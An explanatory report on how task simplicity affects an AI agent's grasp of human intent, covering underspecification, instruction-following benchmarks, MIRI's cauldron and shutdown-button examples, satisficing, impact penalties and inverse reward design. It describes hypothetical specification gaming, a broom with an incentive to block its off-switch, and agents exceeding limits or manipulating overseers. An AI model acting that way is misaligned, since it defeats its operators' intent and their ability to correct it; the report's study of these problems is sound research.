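# How task simplicity affects whether an AI agent understands what a human asked for

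## What counts as a simple task and as understanding a request

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks through tools. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command, a file edit or a call to another service. The surrounding software, or harness, runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the work ends. People direct agents in ordinary language, and many assume that an agent will understand a simple request more reliably than a complicated or open-ended one. Testing that assumption requires careful definitions of "simple" and "understand".

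A programmer might routinely ask an agent to "clean up the old branches". A branch is a line of work on a program's code, separate from the main version, and teams accumulate dozens of them. This five-word request leaves open whether to delete the branches or archive them. "Old" could describe a branch that was created long ago, one that nobody has touched for months, or one whose work has already gone into the main version. The programmer may mean only the copies on their own machine, or also the shared copies that colleagues depend on. A two-year-old branch may be indispensable because it supports a released product, and another branch may hold the only copy of somebody's unfinished work. A colleague would fill most of these gaps without noticing them, but the agent also has to fill them and may do so wrongly.

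Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, list deleting stale branches as a routine operation for software teams. They distinguish three things that a request can leave open: the action, the object, and the environment in which the action takes place, which may be a contained test area or a system that other people share. They take these categories from a US government standard for access control, which bases authorisation decisions on the same three attributes and the identity of whoever is acting. They are more concerned about an agent that does a plausible job on the wrong object, in the wrong environment or on too wide a scale than about one that fails to finish.

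### Intent and specification

Intent is what the person wants done, including what they did not say. The specification is what the agent is given to work from, such as an instruction, a test or, in training, a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour). A task is underspecified when the specification does not determine which task the person intended.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), make the same distinction and add a third term. Their example is a robot that moves a mug. The "ideal specification" is what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place within a certain time with nothing broken. The "design specification" is the formula the designer writes, which might penalise slowness or a wrong final position and reward distance from other objects as a proxy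 for not breaking anything. The "revealed specification" is what the robot then does. A robot might satisfy such a formula and still defeat its purpose, a failure that researchers call specification gaming.

A request can be underspecified because it is ambiguous or because it leaves out information. In a request to delete old branches, "old" is ambiguous because it has several reasonable readings. The request also leaves out the rule that release branches must be kept. An agent can discover an ambiguity by examining the wording, but to notice missing information it must already know what such a request should contain or look beyond the request.

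Both problems also occur between people. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) draws on nine fields of research to sort misunderstandings into eleven mechanisms, and works through nine cases. In one, a mother asks Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television, but Claire thinks she means the oven alarm. The mother corrects her in the next turn. In another, a stylised clinical handover, one clinician tells a colleague that a patient has some abdominal discomfort. The speaker has in mind moderate pain and a blood count that suggests internal bleeding, assumes the colleague does too, and doesn't mention the bleeding. The colleague takes the remark to mean routine discomfort after surgery, and neither of them checks. "Some" is vague, but a more exact description of the pain would still not have told the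 colleague about the bleeding.

Sometimes people make a request before they know what they want. In one of Abbaschian's cases, a manager asks for someone to look into the Henderson account, rejects the written risk analysis that comes back, and asks first for a call to the client and then for a short summary. No wording of the first request could have conveyed what the manager wanted. Abbaschian calls this "Intent Underspecification". Ji and colleagues use "underspecification" differently, for cases where the intent is settled but the instruction doesn't fully express it.

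### Three reasons for a wrong result

Suppose the agent deletes a branch the programmer needed. It may have misread the request, taking "old" to refer to the date the branch was created. It may have understood the request but lacked the skill to carry it out, and so got the command that lists finished branches wrong. Or it may have understood the request and been able to carry it out, but done something else, perhaps because its training rewarded results that merely look tidy. Clearer wording helps prevent misreading, but it does little for a lack of skill and probably less for an agent that understands the request and acts against it.

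Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, built a definition around this difference in 2018. He calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, a property now often called intent alignment. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or ability, so an aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction. In his example, an aligned assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Learning more about the operator would make the assistant better at its job but not more aligned. The assistant would also have to judge whether the choice of fruit mattered enough to ask the operator for clarification.

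In *What is the alignment problem?*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates failures of capability from failures of alignment. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Misreading a request does not fit neatly into either category. Taken literally, these definitions make an agent misaligned if it could have deleted the right branches but misread "old", unless skill at reading requests is part of capability. Under Christiano's definition, the same agent may be perfectly aligned. A study of whether simple tasks are easier to understand therefore has to distinguish misreading from incompetence and bad motive.

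Abbaschian's formal definition does this. Let *M* be the meaning that the speaker sought to communicate and *M̂* the meaning that the listener reconstructed. A misunderstanding occurs when

*d*(*M*, *M̂*) ≥ *τ*,

where *d* measures the distance between the two meanings and *τ* is the point at which the difference would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion. Ambiguity alone does not qualify, since the listener may happen to pick the intended reading. Nor does a case in which the listener understands the message and then rejects it, which is disagreement. Abbaschian does not give *d* or *τ* a numerical form, and presents the nine cases as illustrations of the scheme, not as a validation of it.

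An experimenter never observes *M̂* and has to infer it from behaviour, including which branches the agent deleted, what it wrote, and whether it asked anything. Leike gives the example of a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden them to give it, and the caller cannot tell which. Success can also mislead, because an agent that picks at random between two candidate branches will delete the right one half the time without understanding which was meant.

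Experimental design can help show why an agent failed. Ji and colleagues keep the environment, the tools and the correct action fixed and change only the wording of the request. If an agent succeeds with fully explicit wording but fails with vaguer wording, it probably doesn't lack the skill to perform the operation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) uses partial credit instead. Its benchmark gives models short writing tasks with up to twelve rules at once, and records both whether the text meets each rule and how close it comes. A 48-word text fails a target of 50 words but scores about 0.96. Vasileva interprets such near misses as a sign that the model understood the rule but could not fully follow it. This inference is fair for unusual rules but weaker when the model's usual output would be close to the target anyway.

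### Four senses of simplicity

A request can be simple because it contains few requirements, leaves little unsaid, has a bounded goal, or comes with little context for the agent to take in. A bounded task is one an agent can finish with limited effort, time and side effects. An open-ended task leaves its end point, methods or limits largely to the agent. Context is everything the agent can see when it acts, including the request, files, tool descriptions and earlier messages.

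Tasks often have some of these properties without the others. "Clean up the old branches" states about one requirement and leaves nearly everything unsaid. If the programmer added the repository, the fourteen branches to delete, the two exceptions and the order of work, the message would leave almost nothing unsaid but would contain well over a dozen requirements. "Delete the old one" sets a clearly bounded goal of a single deletion, but if three branches fit the description, the agent cannot know which to remove. An agent that sees only a list of branch names has very little to read, so it cannot learn that the team's release calendar protects one of them.

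*Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, varies both how much the agents must read and how much they must do. The teams work from a manual and must make a required number of cuts. Enlarging the manual's lookup table from three rows to a full grid left average success at 79%, while raising the number of cuts from one to three lowered it to 59%. The pattern reversed in a second group of variants, where a larger table lowered success by five percentage points and doubling the cuts did not lower it. Each model made only nine attempts at each variant, so the results do not settle whether having less to read or less to do matters more.

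### The claim and its simplest argument

This report tests the claim that an agent is more likely to understand what a person wanted when the task is simpler. Rudner and Toner give the version most common in AI policy, which is that good proxies are harder to find for more complex tasks. A proxy is a simplified objective that designers write down in place of what they really want. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has advanced fastest where good enough proxies are easy to find. In image classification, for instance, "misclassify as few of these training images as possible" is a good enough proxy for "classify any image correctly". They argue that specification problems are unlikely to cause major harm as long as applications stay simple and limited in scope.

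Rudner and Toner are writing about the objective that shapes a system during training, however, not a request to a finished agent. A language model has already learned a great deal about what people usually mean, and a short instruction can rely on that knowledge where a bare reward function cannot. Rudner and Toner also qualify their own argument, noting that even simple objectives are difficult for a system to learn when they take many steps to reach. Several of their examples of failure involve very simple objectives, such as a recommendation system that maximises the time users spend on a site, or a company rule that employees attend a training session once a year. The purpose behind the objective was complicated in those cases, so a simple specification is no evidence that the task itself is simple.

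A more direct argument for the claim is arithmetical. Suppose that a request contains *n* requirements, that the agent understands each one with probability *p*, and that understanding one has no bearing on understanding another. The probability that it understands them all is then

*p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.98, this is about 0.82 for ten requirements and 0.36 for fifty, and it drops below one half at the thirty-fifth, even if none of the requirements is difficult. For a 90% chance with fifty requirements, the agent would need a *p* of about 0.998.

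Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether multiplying the success rates for individual instructions predicts how often a model follows all of them. They measured whether models followed instructions, which depends on skill as well as understanding. The writing tasks had up to ten simple instructions, such as including a keyword. When they measured the individual rates one instruction at a time, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 0.34 on average. When they measured each rate with the other nine instructions present, the error fell to 0.02. Multiplying therefore worked, but *p*, the success rate for each instruction, changed as *n*, the number of instructions, grew. In their programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, kept to a limit on line length 97% of the time when that was the only style rule and 2% of the time when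 there were five others.

Vasileva found a similar pattern in fifteen newer models. Each added rule reduced the average success rate per rule to about 92% of its previous level. Failures on different rules were almost uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.067), but they tended to occur together when the rules depended on the same feature of the text. For example, a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that counts sentences.

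So with a constant *p*, the formula can overestimate or underestimate success. In *Sanzaru*, a 79% success rate on one cut would predict 31% for five independent cuts, but the teams achieved 52% because a team that has worked out a procedure for its first cut can reuse it. Averages also distort the prediction. With eight rules in force, Vasileva's models met an individual rule about 41% of the time, which would predict meeting all eight in less than 0.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.7%. One likely reason is that the average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones supply most of the complete successes.

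The most serious problem with the formula is that *n* counts every requirement as if it were stated equally clearly. In "clean up the old branches", most of the requirements exist only in the programmer's head, and the agent's chance of recovering each of those may be far below 0.98. Spelling them out raises both the number of stated requirements and the probability that the agent understands each one. Suppose that an agent interprets the five-word request correctly 60% of the time. If a longer version had ten explicit conditions, each understood with probability 0.98, the agent would interpret it correctly 82% of the time. The longer version would do worse than the original only if it had more than twenty-five conditions. The 60% is an invented figure, and only experiments can establish how often real agents recover what a short request leaves out.

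## A bounded task for a very capable agent: filling a cauldron

Alignment researchers debated the value of bounded tasks years before anyone ran language models as agents, and they had far more capable systems in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that the builders of an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) give it limited orders one at a time instead of asking it to pursue human values in general. He called such a system a task-directed AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of system a "genie", and uses "sovereign" for one that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement.

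Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, gives four reasons why a genie, an AI that carries out tasks for a user, might be safer. The user can answer questions before and during the work. Each task is bounded, so the work comes to an end. An AI that only completes such tasks needs less power than one that manages the long-term future, so its builders can restrict it. And one safe way of doing one valuable task may be easier to identify than everything people value. For example, a cure for cancer that doesn't kill patients or cause other harm is difficult to describe, but the description can leave out most of ethics.

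The first of these advantages depends on the AI recognising that a situation is ambiguous. A powerful system is no more certain to do this than a coding agent with a list of old branches. Limited orders also keep tempting users, because each new order is another chance to misuse the system. Yudkowsky thought the proposal might only turn an impossible alignment problem into an extraordinarily hard one.

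The plan also needs a task important enough to justify the effort. MIRI's researchers wanted the least capable system that could end the period when somebody might build a disastrous AI. They wanted it to do as little else as possible, because each added ability or complication in the goal would raise the risk of an accident. Even the simplest task that would achieve this is enormous, though bounded.

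### Identifying the task

The task identification problem is how to tell the AI its next task and establish which outcomes would count as completing it. Arbital's main example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI would defeat the purpose of the order if it painted everything in the world pink to be sure of catching every car, or if it used white paint under pink light because white paint was cheaper. It might also build painting machines that kept copying themselves after the last car was done. Although the order is simple, there is no obvious end to the list of unwanted ways to fulfil it.

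Some AGI designs would accept only labelled examples, so a programmer might be unable to describe the task in ordinary language. If the programmer holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam as an example of the goal, the system receives only a grid of pixels. That grid fits the goal of painting cars, but also the goals of getting more pink pixels into the camera or getting the programmer to show more pictures. Similarly, one person might hold up strawberries and other objects while another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The concepts "strawberry" and "whatever makes that person press the button" agree on every training example. An AI that learned the second concept might later look for ways to manipulate the person at the button.

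A commenter on the page recalls a small real case described by the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her group demonstrated a task to a robot, probably putting a block into a slot, and trained it to recognise success and then to produce what it recognised. The robot positioned the block so that it appeared in the camera images to be in the slot, though it was far away. The researchers apparently fixed the problem by adding information about the robot's joint positions.

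Simplicity can make this problem worse, because a learning system tends to learn the simplest rule that fits its examples. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, an army trained a program to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy days. "Bright picture" is a much simpler rule than "camouflaged tank", and it sorts the photographs perfectly. A better system would detect that more than one fairly simple rule fits and have the user choose the one they meant.

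Another proposal is to have the system learn a concept that is both simple and narrow. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "odd numbers" and "primes from 3 to 19" both fit, but the second rule includes far fewer numbers that nobody has checked. An AI that learned the narrower sort of concept from twenty burritos should make a twenty-first much like them, without anyone having to show it a poisonous burrito labeled as bad. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) points out that a concept can also be too narrow. A system that accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers in its training data as screwdrivers can never make a new one.

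### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano made a related distinction between two kinds of value learning, in which an AI infers what people want from evidence such as their words and behaviour. In narrow value learning, the AI learns a person's current subgoals and instrumental preferences, which are preferences for things that serve a further end. For example, it learns that someone wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anybody, or wants to fix a bug without introducing others. In ambitious value learning, the AI learns everything the person values, including very long-term outcomes. An AI that succeeded at this could continue to pursue the person's goals after their death, and might choose very different subgoals from theirs.

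Christiano considered the ambitious version so difficult that it was unclear how to achieve it even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and the AI would have to extend those answers to population ethics and technologies that do not exist yet. The narrow version does not require this, and where a person's preferences are inconsistent, the AI only has to do as well as a human assistant would.

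An assistant that helps only with people's existing subgoals may be less useful, because it would not obviously use a sufficiently capable machine's ability to make much better long-term plans than any human could. Christiano conceded that perhaps only the ambitious version would solve the problem that ultimately matters, but he argued that the narrow version could achieve more than it seems to. People's instrumental goals include staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and working out what they want, and an AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, or help them with many short-term goals that together form a sophisticated plan.

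But even a narrow learner has to look beyond the request, because someone who asks for an appointment on Tuesday will probably not mention that they also want to avoid inconveniencing anyone.

### Why the broom keeps pouring

In a 2017 talk at Google, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the film *Fantasia* to argue that even a small, clearly bounded goal can produce unlimited effort. In the film, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagined Mickey doing this by writing a program with a score, *U*, that is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the broom action with the highest expected score. In the film the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods, which Soares considered fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

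He gave two explanations. The first is that the score omits nearly everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. The second concerns the word "expected". When a score can only be 1 or 0, its expected value is simply the probability of getting a 1:

*E*[*U* | *a*] = *P*(full | *a*),

where *a* is an action. A broom that is 99.9% sure of success therefore has an expected score of 0.999. If another bucket would raise its confidence to 99.99%, the expected score rises by 0.0009. The gain is tiny, but nothing in the score weighs against it, so the broom fetches the bucket. The cauldron might have a leak, after all, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

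Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* goes through a version with tighter limits. Mickey now wants the cauldron at least 90% full by one o'clock, and no outcome can score above 1. The goal concerns one container and a fixed period, and limited effort seems enough to reach the maximum. But the broom's camera may be faulty, or its memory corrupted, so a reasonable agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. There can then be an endless series of plans *π*₁, *π*₂, *π*₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

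*E*[*U* | *π*₁] < *E*[*U* | *π*₂] < *E*[*U* | *π*₃] < …

and the broom prefers whichever is the most laborious that it can manage. The goal has an upper limit, but the effort does not.

Penalizing effort would change the broom's calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra bucket cuts the remaining chance of failure to a tenth of what it was and subtracts a millionth of a point from the broom's score. If the chance of success starts at 99.9%, the fourth extra bucket would add only 0.9 millionths of a point, less than the penalty, so the broom would stop after three. But the penalty covers only what Mickey thought to include. If the broom builds a second broom to carry the water, the second broom's work may not count as effort, and there is still no penalty for wetting the floor.

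Soares also considered a button that suspends the broom. If the broom expects a lower score when somebody presses the button, it has a reason to prevent the press. Mickey could rewrite the score so that a press changes the goal from filling the cauldron to being suspended, but if one of these goals is easier to achieve than the other, the broom gains by influencing whether anyone presses. Researchers wanted a design in which the operator can switch between the two goals, the agent has no incentive to interfere with the choice, and the agent takes care not to break the switch by accident. One candidate gives the broom the same expected score whether or not anyone presses the button. This removes the incentive to interfere, but the broom then acts as though a press had zero probability, and would approve an update that deleted the button's code as unused. As of the talk, no known design met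 all three conditions, even though "stop when I press this" is about as short and bounded as a request can be.

### Making an agent stop

One repair is to replace maximising with satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. In Arbital's version, the broom may adopt any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. It can then carry out a plan that will probably fill the cauldron and stop there, without looking for ever better plans. But flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron with a probability above 0.95, so the rule allows a modest plan without requiring one. Taylor and colleagues describe the same flaw, which Bostrom had acknowledged, in a system asked to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which would meet the target. A satisficer could even rewrite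 itself as a maximiser, since that would also be good enough.

Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule in 2015, which she called quantilization. The agent starts with a probability distribution over actions, ranks the actions by their chance of success, and draws at random from, say, the top 1% of the distribution. No action becomes more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the original distribution. If that distribution represents ordinary, fairly safe behaviour, the expected harm is therefore at most a hundred times that of an ordinary action, even if nobody has written down what the harms are. The distribution is hard to choose because a random draw from it must be safe, but its top 1% must also contain actions that are likely to complete the task. For a task that no person has ever accomplished, ordinary behaviour may contain no such actions.

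An impact penalty addresses side effects more directly. The hope is that "large effect" is easier to define than "bad effect", because the second depends on everything people value and the first might not. An agent that avoids all large effects, or checks them with the user first, would then avoid the large bad ones as well. Taylor and colleagues describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that compares the agent's plan *π* with a plan of doing nothing, written ∅. Let *V* be a summary of a few important features of the world. The impact of the plan is

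*D*(*P*(*V* | *π*), *P*(*V* | ∅)),

where *D* measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. The further the plan moves the world from where it would otherwise have been, the larger the penalty.

Suppose someone asks the AI to build a house for a homeless family. Tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials would count as a large impact, as it should. But the effects of the family living in the house, including those on their work and the local economy, would count too. The agent could lower its penalty by building the house and then keeping the family out. It could also cancel out the good its work did, freeze everything within reach so that little changes, or alter people's memories so that nobody notices what it has done.

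Taylor and colleagues suggest that the penalty might apply only to effects that do not follow from achieving the goal. It would then cover the destruction of the neighbours' houses but not the family's better life, which follows from the completion of the house. However, this rule would also exempt the eventual collapse of a badly built house, which nobody wants, and penalise spending money on materials, which the user accepts. They therefore suggest also asking the operator about likely effects, which makes the penalty depend on the human judgement it was meant to replace.

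A low-impact agent may still try far too hard. It could put enormous effort into making a very small impact slightly smaller, and hunt for loopholes in the definition of low impact. The user wants an agent that does the job fairly well, keeps side effects fairly low and then stops, which is called mild optimisation. Many existing AI systems behave this way because they can't do more, but a more capable system would need the restraint built in. Taylor and colleagues note that nobody knew how to penalise excessive optimisation, because there was no settled way to measure optimisation. The restraint would also have to survive the agent's own decisions, so that the agent did not, for instance, create a helper that optimised harder. Restraining the top-level goal would not be enough if some part of the system, such as a routine that saves memory, pursued its own target without limit.

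These repairs and objections date from about 2016, and one commenter on the first Arbital page already doubted that researchers should design each repair by hand. The commenter thought the AI should treat an order to paint cars pink as evidence of which individual steps the user would approve. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the system would learn to avoid them as it learned everything else. Researchers would then find out by experiment which parts are hard to learn. The main worry about this approach, raised in the same discussion, is that a system might seem to have learned restraint perfectly because the tests resemble its training, and nobody would discover otherwise until it was acting where a mistake could not be undone.

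### Whether language models answer the example

Language models seem to be the kind of learned solution the commenter hoped for. A model controlling a robot would be unlikely to conclude that a user who asked it to fill a cauldron wanted a flood. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that this should have changed some minds at MIRI. He distinguishes specifying what people want from motivating an AI to pursue it, and cites the cauldron as evidence that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said, and could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person. He therefore did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks.

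Barnett argues that an AI that understands what people value might withhold that knowledge or lie about it, whereas engineers can get GPT-4's judgements by asking and could in principle use them as part of another system's objective. He does not claim that MIRI expected AI to be incapable of understanding people, or that GPT-4 cares about human values. A year later, he argued more simply that older thought experiments imagined an AI that pursued a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, and that language models mostly don't treat instructions like that.

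Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, answers that this misreads the example. He says the broom has the wrong utility function, meaning that it pursues the wrong thing, but has no false beliefs about what "fill" or "cauldron" means. He claims that even small tasks are "unnatural" in the technical sense that it is hard to rank all possible states of the world so that an agent pushing as far up the ranking as it can will complete the task without serious harm. No obvious patch, he argues, makes this easier.

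In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He writes that he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his argument, the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, where errors are dangerous. He has since added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 essay about a device that grants wishes too literally, saying the essay is about what a superintelligence would have to want, not what it could understand.

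Other commenters tried to identify the source of the disagreement. One summarised Barnett as saying that a few lines of code can now refer to human values, since a program can call GPT and ask what is good. Another objected that a program can also dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. A third replied that the person on the telephone would lack context and be too slow to consult on every decision, while a language model built into the agent need not have either problem. Commenters also disagreed about the repairs. One argued that people don't hold the values an AI most needs, such as low impact and mild optimisation, so a model could not learn them from human writing. The reply was that people write about keeping to instructions and not overdoing things all the time.

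Soares's explanation of the flood partly supports both sides. The first difficulty he identified was a failure of specification, because Mickey's score left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett is right that the example was partly about this, and that language models have made it much less of a problem for everyday requests. The second difficulty was that the broom maximises its score. Better language skills don't fix this, because it would be a problem even if the broom knew exactly what Mickey meant, so Bensinger's reply holds for that part of the example.

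His reply does not establish that real agents work like the broom. Another participant in the debate pointed out that an AI can complete a small task without ranking every possible state of the world, and that engineers were already connecting language models to robots and getting them to follow ordinary commands. The same participant said MIRI would probably answer that this will stop working once AI systems make plans too complicated for people to supervise. GPT-4's sensible behavior cannot refute that prediction, which is about future systems, but the prediction is not evidence that current agents misbehave.

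The strength of the agent's search connects the two arguments. Suppose an agent uses a language model to judge its plans, and one in every ten thousand possible plans is a harmful one that the model wrongly gives top marks. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, while one that considers a million would encounter about a hundred on average, even though the model understands people equally well in both cases. Soares made a similar point when he replied to Barnett that the ability to answer ethical questions as well as a person can does not provide a concept that remains safe when a powerful system optimises for it.

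It is also hard to tell from behaviour which side is right about today's models. One commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them, and nobody in the exchange proposed a decisive test. Vojta Kovarik, who sympathises with MIRI's position, granted that current models care about their users' preferences, but said the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly. He would become more optimistic if developers could build models that nobody could trick into ignoring their rules, without relying on separate filters. Cases from 2026 in which agents exceeded their instructions are relevant to the same question, but only where the record shows whether the agent had understood its limits.

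A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, suggests how understanding might help with motivation. Language models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean very early in their development. The essay accepts that a system can know these concepts without being moved by them, but argues that learning them so early makes it more likely that training will build the system's motives out of them. Evolution could not build human motives out of the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because early humans did not have that concept. The argument is a reason to expect that an agent that understands "just fill the cauldron" will more often want to do just that. How much more often depends on what training rewards, and a person who writes the reward by hand can leave out as much as Mickey did.

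## Specifying a robot's goal one environment at a time

Mickey's score, 1 for a full cauldron and 0 for anything else, is a very small reward function. Robotics engineers usually need larger ones, because their robots have to balance several aims at once. A reward function gives a number to every path the robot could take, and planning software then looks for the path with the highest number. In the usual linear form, the designer picks some measurable features of a path, such as how close it comes to a person, and gives each feature a weight:

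*R*(*ξ*; *θ*) = *θ*₁*φ*₁(*ξ*) + *θ*₂*φ*₂(*ξ*) + … + *θ*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*ξ*).

Here *ξ* is the path, *φ*₁(*ξ*) is the amount of the first feature along it, and *θ*₁ is the weight of that feature.

Designers may know what good behaviour looks like without being able to express it in numbers, so they tend to find the weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight teams of researchers who described their process had adjusted the weights or features by hand until the system learned to drive acceptably. Trial and error is frustrating when the same weights have to work in many places, because a change that keeps a household robot away from a vase in one kitchen may send it too close to a person in another.

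Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested whether people specify a robot's goal better when they can write a separate reward for each environment. They kept participants' intent the same and varied how many environments each reward had to cover.

### A written reward as evidence of intent

A robot with five separate rewards still needs a single reward for places its designer never considered, and the five may conflict. Ratner and colleagues adapted their solution from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which describes an imaginary engineer called Alice. She wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests her reward only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, for which her reward has no meaningful value, and drives into it.

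In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, not as a definition of it. The method assumes she chose the reward because it produced good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. Those environments contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour. The robot should therefore consider both rewards equally plausible, and if it also plans cautiously, it will go around the lava.

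Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the way people understand "some of the apples are red". A listener usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An agent could interpret a request to delete old branches similarly, by asking which branches the programmer probably had in mind when they wrote it.

### Combining the separate rewards

Suppose the designer writes a reward *θ̃*ᵢ for each training environment *M*ᵢ, and let *ξ*ᵢ be the path the robot takes in *M*ᵢ when it follows that reward. The observation model gives the probability that the designer would write *θ̃*ᵢ if the true reward were *θ*:

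*P*(*θ̃*ᵢ | *θ*, *M*ᵢ) = exp(*β* *R*(*ξ*ᵢ; *θ*)) / *Z*ᵢ(*θ*).

The designer is more likely to write a reward if the resulting path scores well under *θ*. The constant *β* represents the designer's skill. At *β* = 0 the written reward provides no information about *θ*, and a larger *β* corresponds to a designer who makes fewer mistakes. *Z*ᵢ(*θ*) adds up the numerator over all the rewards the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one.

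If each reward depends only on the true reward and its own environment, the evidence multiplies:

*P*(*θ* | *θ̃*₁, …, *θ̃*ₙ) ∝ *P*(*θ*) × *P*(*θ̃*₁ | *θ*, *M*₁) × … × *P*(*θ̃*ₙ | *θ*, *M*ₙ).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate reward after the robot sees everything the designer wrote. *P*(*θ*) is the probability of that reward beforehand. Calculating *Z*ᵢ exactly would require planning a path for every possible reward, so Ratner and colleagues estimated it from a random sample. In new environments, the robot plans with the average of the posterior.

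Suppose a designer writes a separate reward for each of two grids that a robot has to cross. The true penalty (negative reward) per cell is 1 for road, 2 for grass and 5 for water. In environment A, the robot can cross six road cells for a total penalty of 6 or four grass cells for 8, so it should take the road. In environment B, it can cross six grass cells for 12 or three water cells for 15, so it should take the grass. The reward for A only has to penalize grass more than 1.5 times as much as road, and the penalty for water can be anything. The reward for B only has to penalize water more than twice as much as grass, and the penalty for road can be anything.

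Suppose the designer wants a single reward for both environments and settles on penalties of 1, 1.6 and 3.3. The robot behaves correctly in both, since the routes' penalties total 6 and 6.4 in A and 9.6 and 9.9 in B. But in a new environment, where it must cross either four road cells or one water cell, it chooses the water because 3.3 is less than 4. The true penalty for the water is 5, so the road would have been better.

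The posterior can partly correct this. Suppose *β* is 1 and half of all possible rewards lead to each route in each environment. The probability that a designer's reward leads to the correct route is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where *m* is the difference in cost between the routes. Under the true costs, *m* is 2 in A and 3 in B, so the probability that the designer's rewards lead to the correct route in both is about 0.84. Under costs of 1, 1.6 and 3.3, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3, and the probability is about 0.34. If these two sets of costs were the only candidates and were equally likely beforehand, the average cost of water under the posterior would be about 4.5, and the robot would correctly take the four road cells. With more candidates, the result depends heavily on the prior, because the designer's choices would be even more probable under costs of 1, 10 and 100 than under the true costs.

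### The experiments

Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to design rewards for five grid worlds. The participants used sliders to set the weights for different types of terrain, and each of them worked under two conditions. In the separate condition, they worked on one grid world at a time and could use different weights for each. In the joint condition, they saw all five together and had to find one set of weights for all of them. In a second study, another 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. They set four weights, for the arm's distance from the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table.

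The researchers measured the time people took, how easy they found the process and the regret of the resulting reward. Regret is the amount of true reward the robot loses by planning with the wrong reward:

regret = *R*(best path; *θ**) − *R*(chosen path; *θ**),

where *θ** is the true reward. The robot that crossed the water at a cost of 5 instead of the road at 4 had a regret of 1. In the grid-world study, the researchers calculated regret on 100 random environments that the participants had not seen.

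On average across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time, reduced regret by 69.8% and raised the ease-of-use score by 84.6%. All the differences were statistically significant, though the time saved in the grid worlds was barely so (*p* = 0.04).

Separate design had two possible advantages in this comparison. People worked on simpler pieces, and the robot treated their rewards as evidence. To separate these effects, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the joint rewards. This lowered the regret from joint design, but separate design still did significantly better. The observation model depends only on the path a reward produces, so a joint reward that produced the correct path in all five environments would provide the same evidence as five successful separate rewards. The remaining difference therefore suggests that people got the paths right more often when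 they handled one environment at a time.

The experiments left out part of what makes real design hard. The researchers needed a known true reward to calculate regret, so they showed participants the desired path in each environment and asked them to reproduce it. Participants only had to translate a visible goal into numbers, whereas a real designer also has to decide what the robot should do. The sliders covered the relevant features, so nobody could forget one the way Alice forgot lava. The results are good evidence about conveying a known intent in pieces, but they provide little evidence about requirements that nobody thinks to state.

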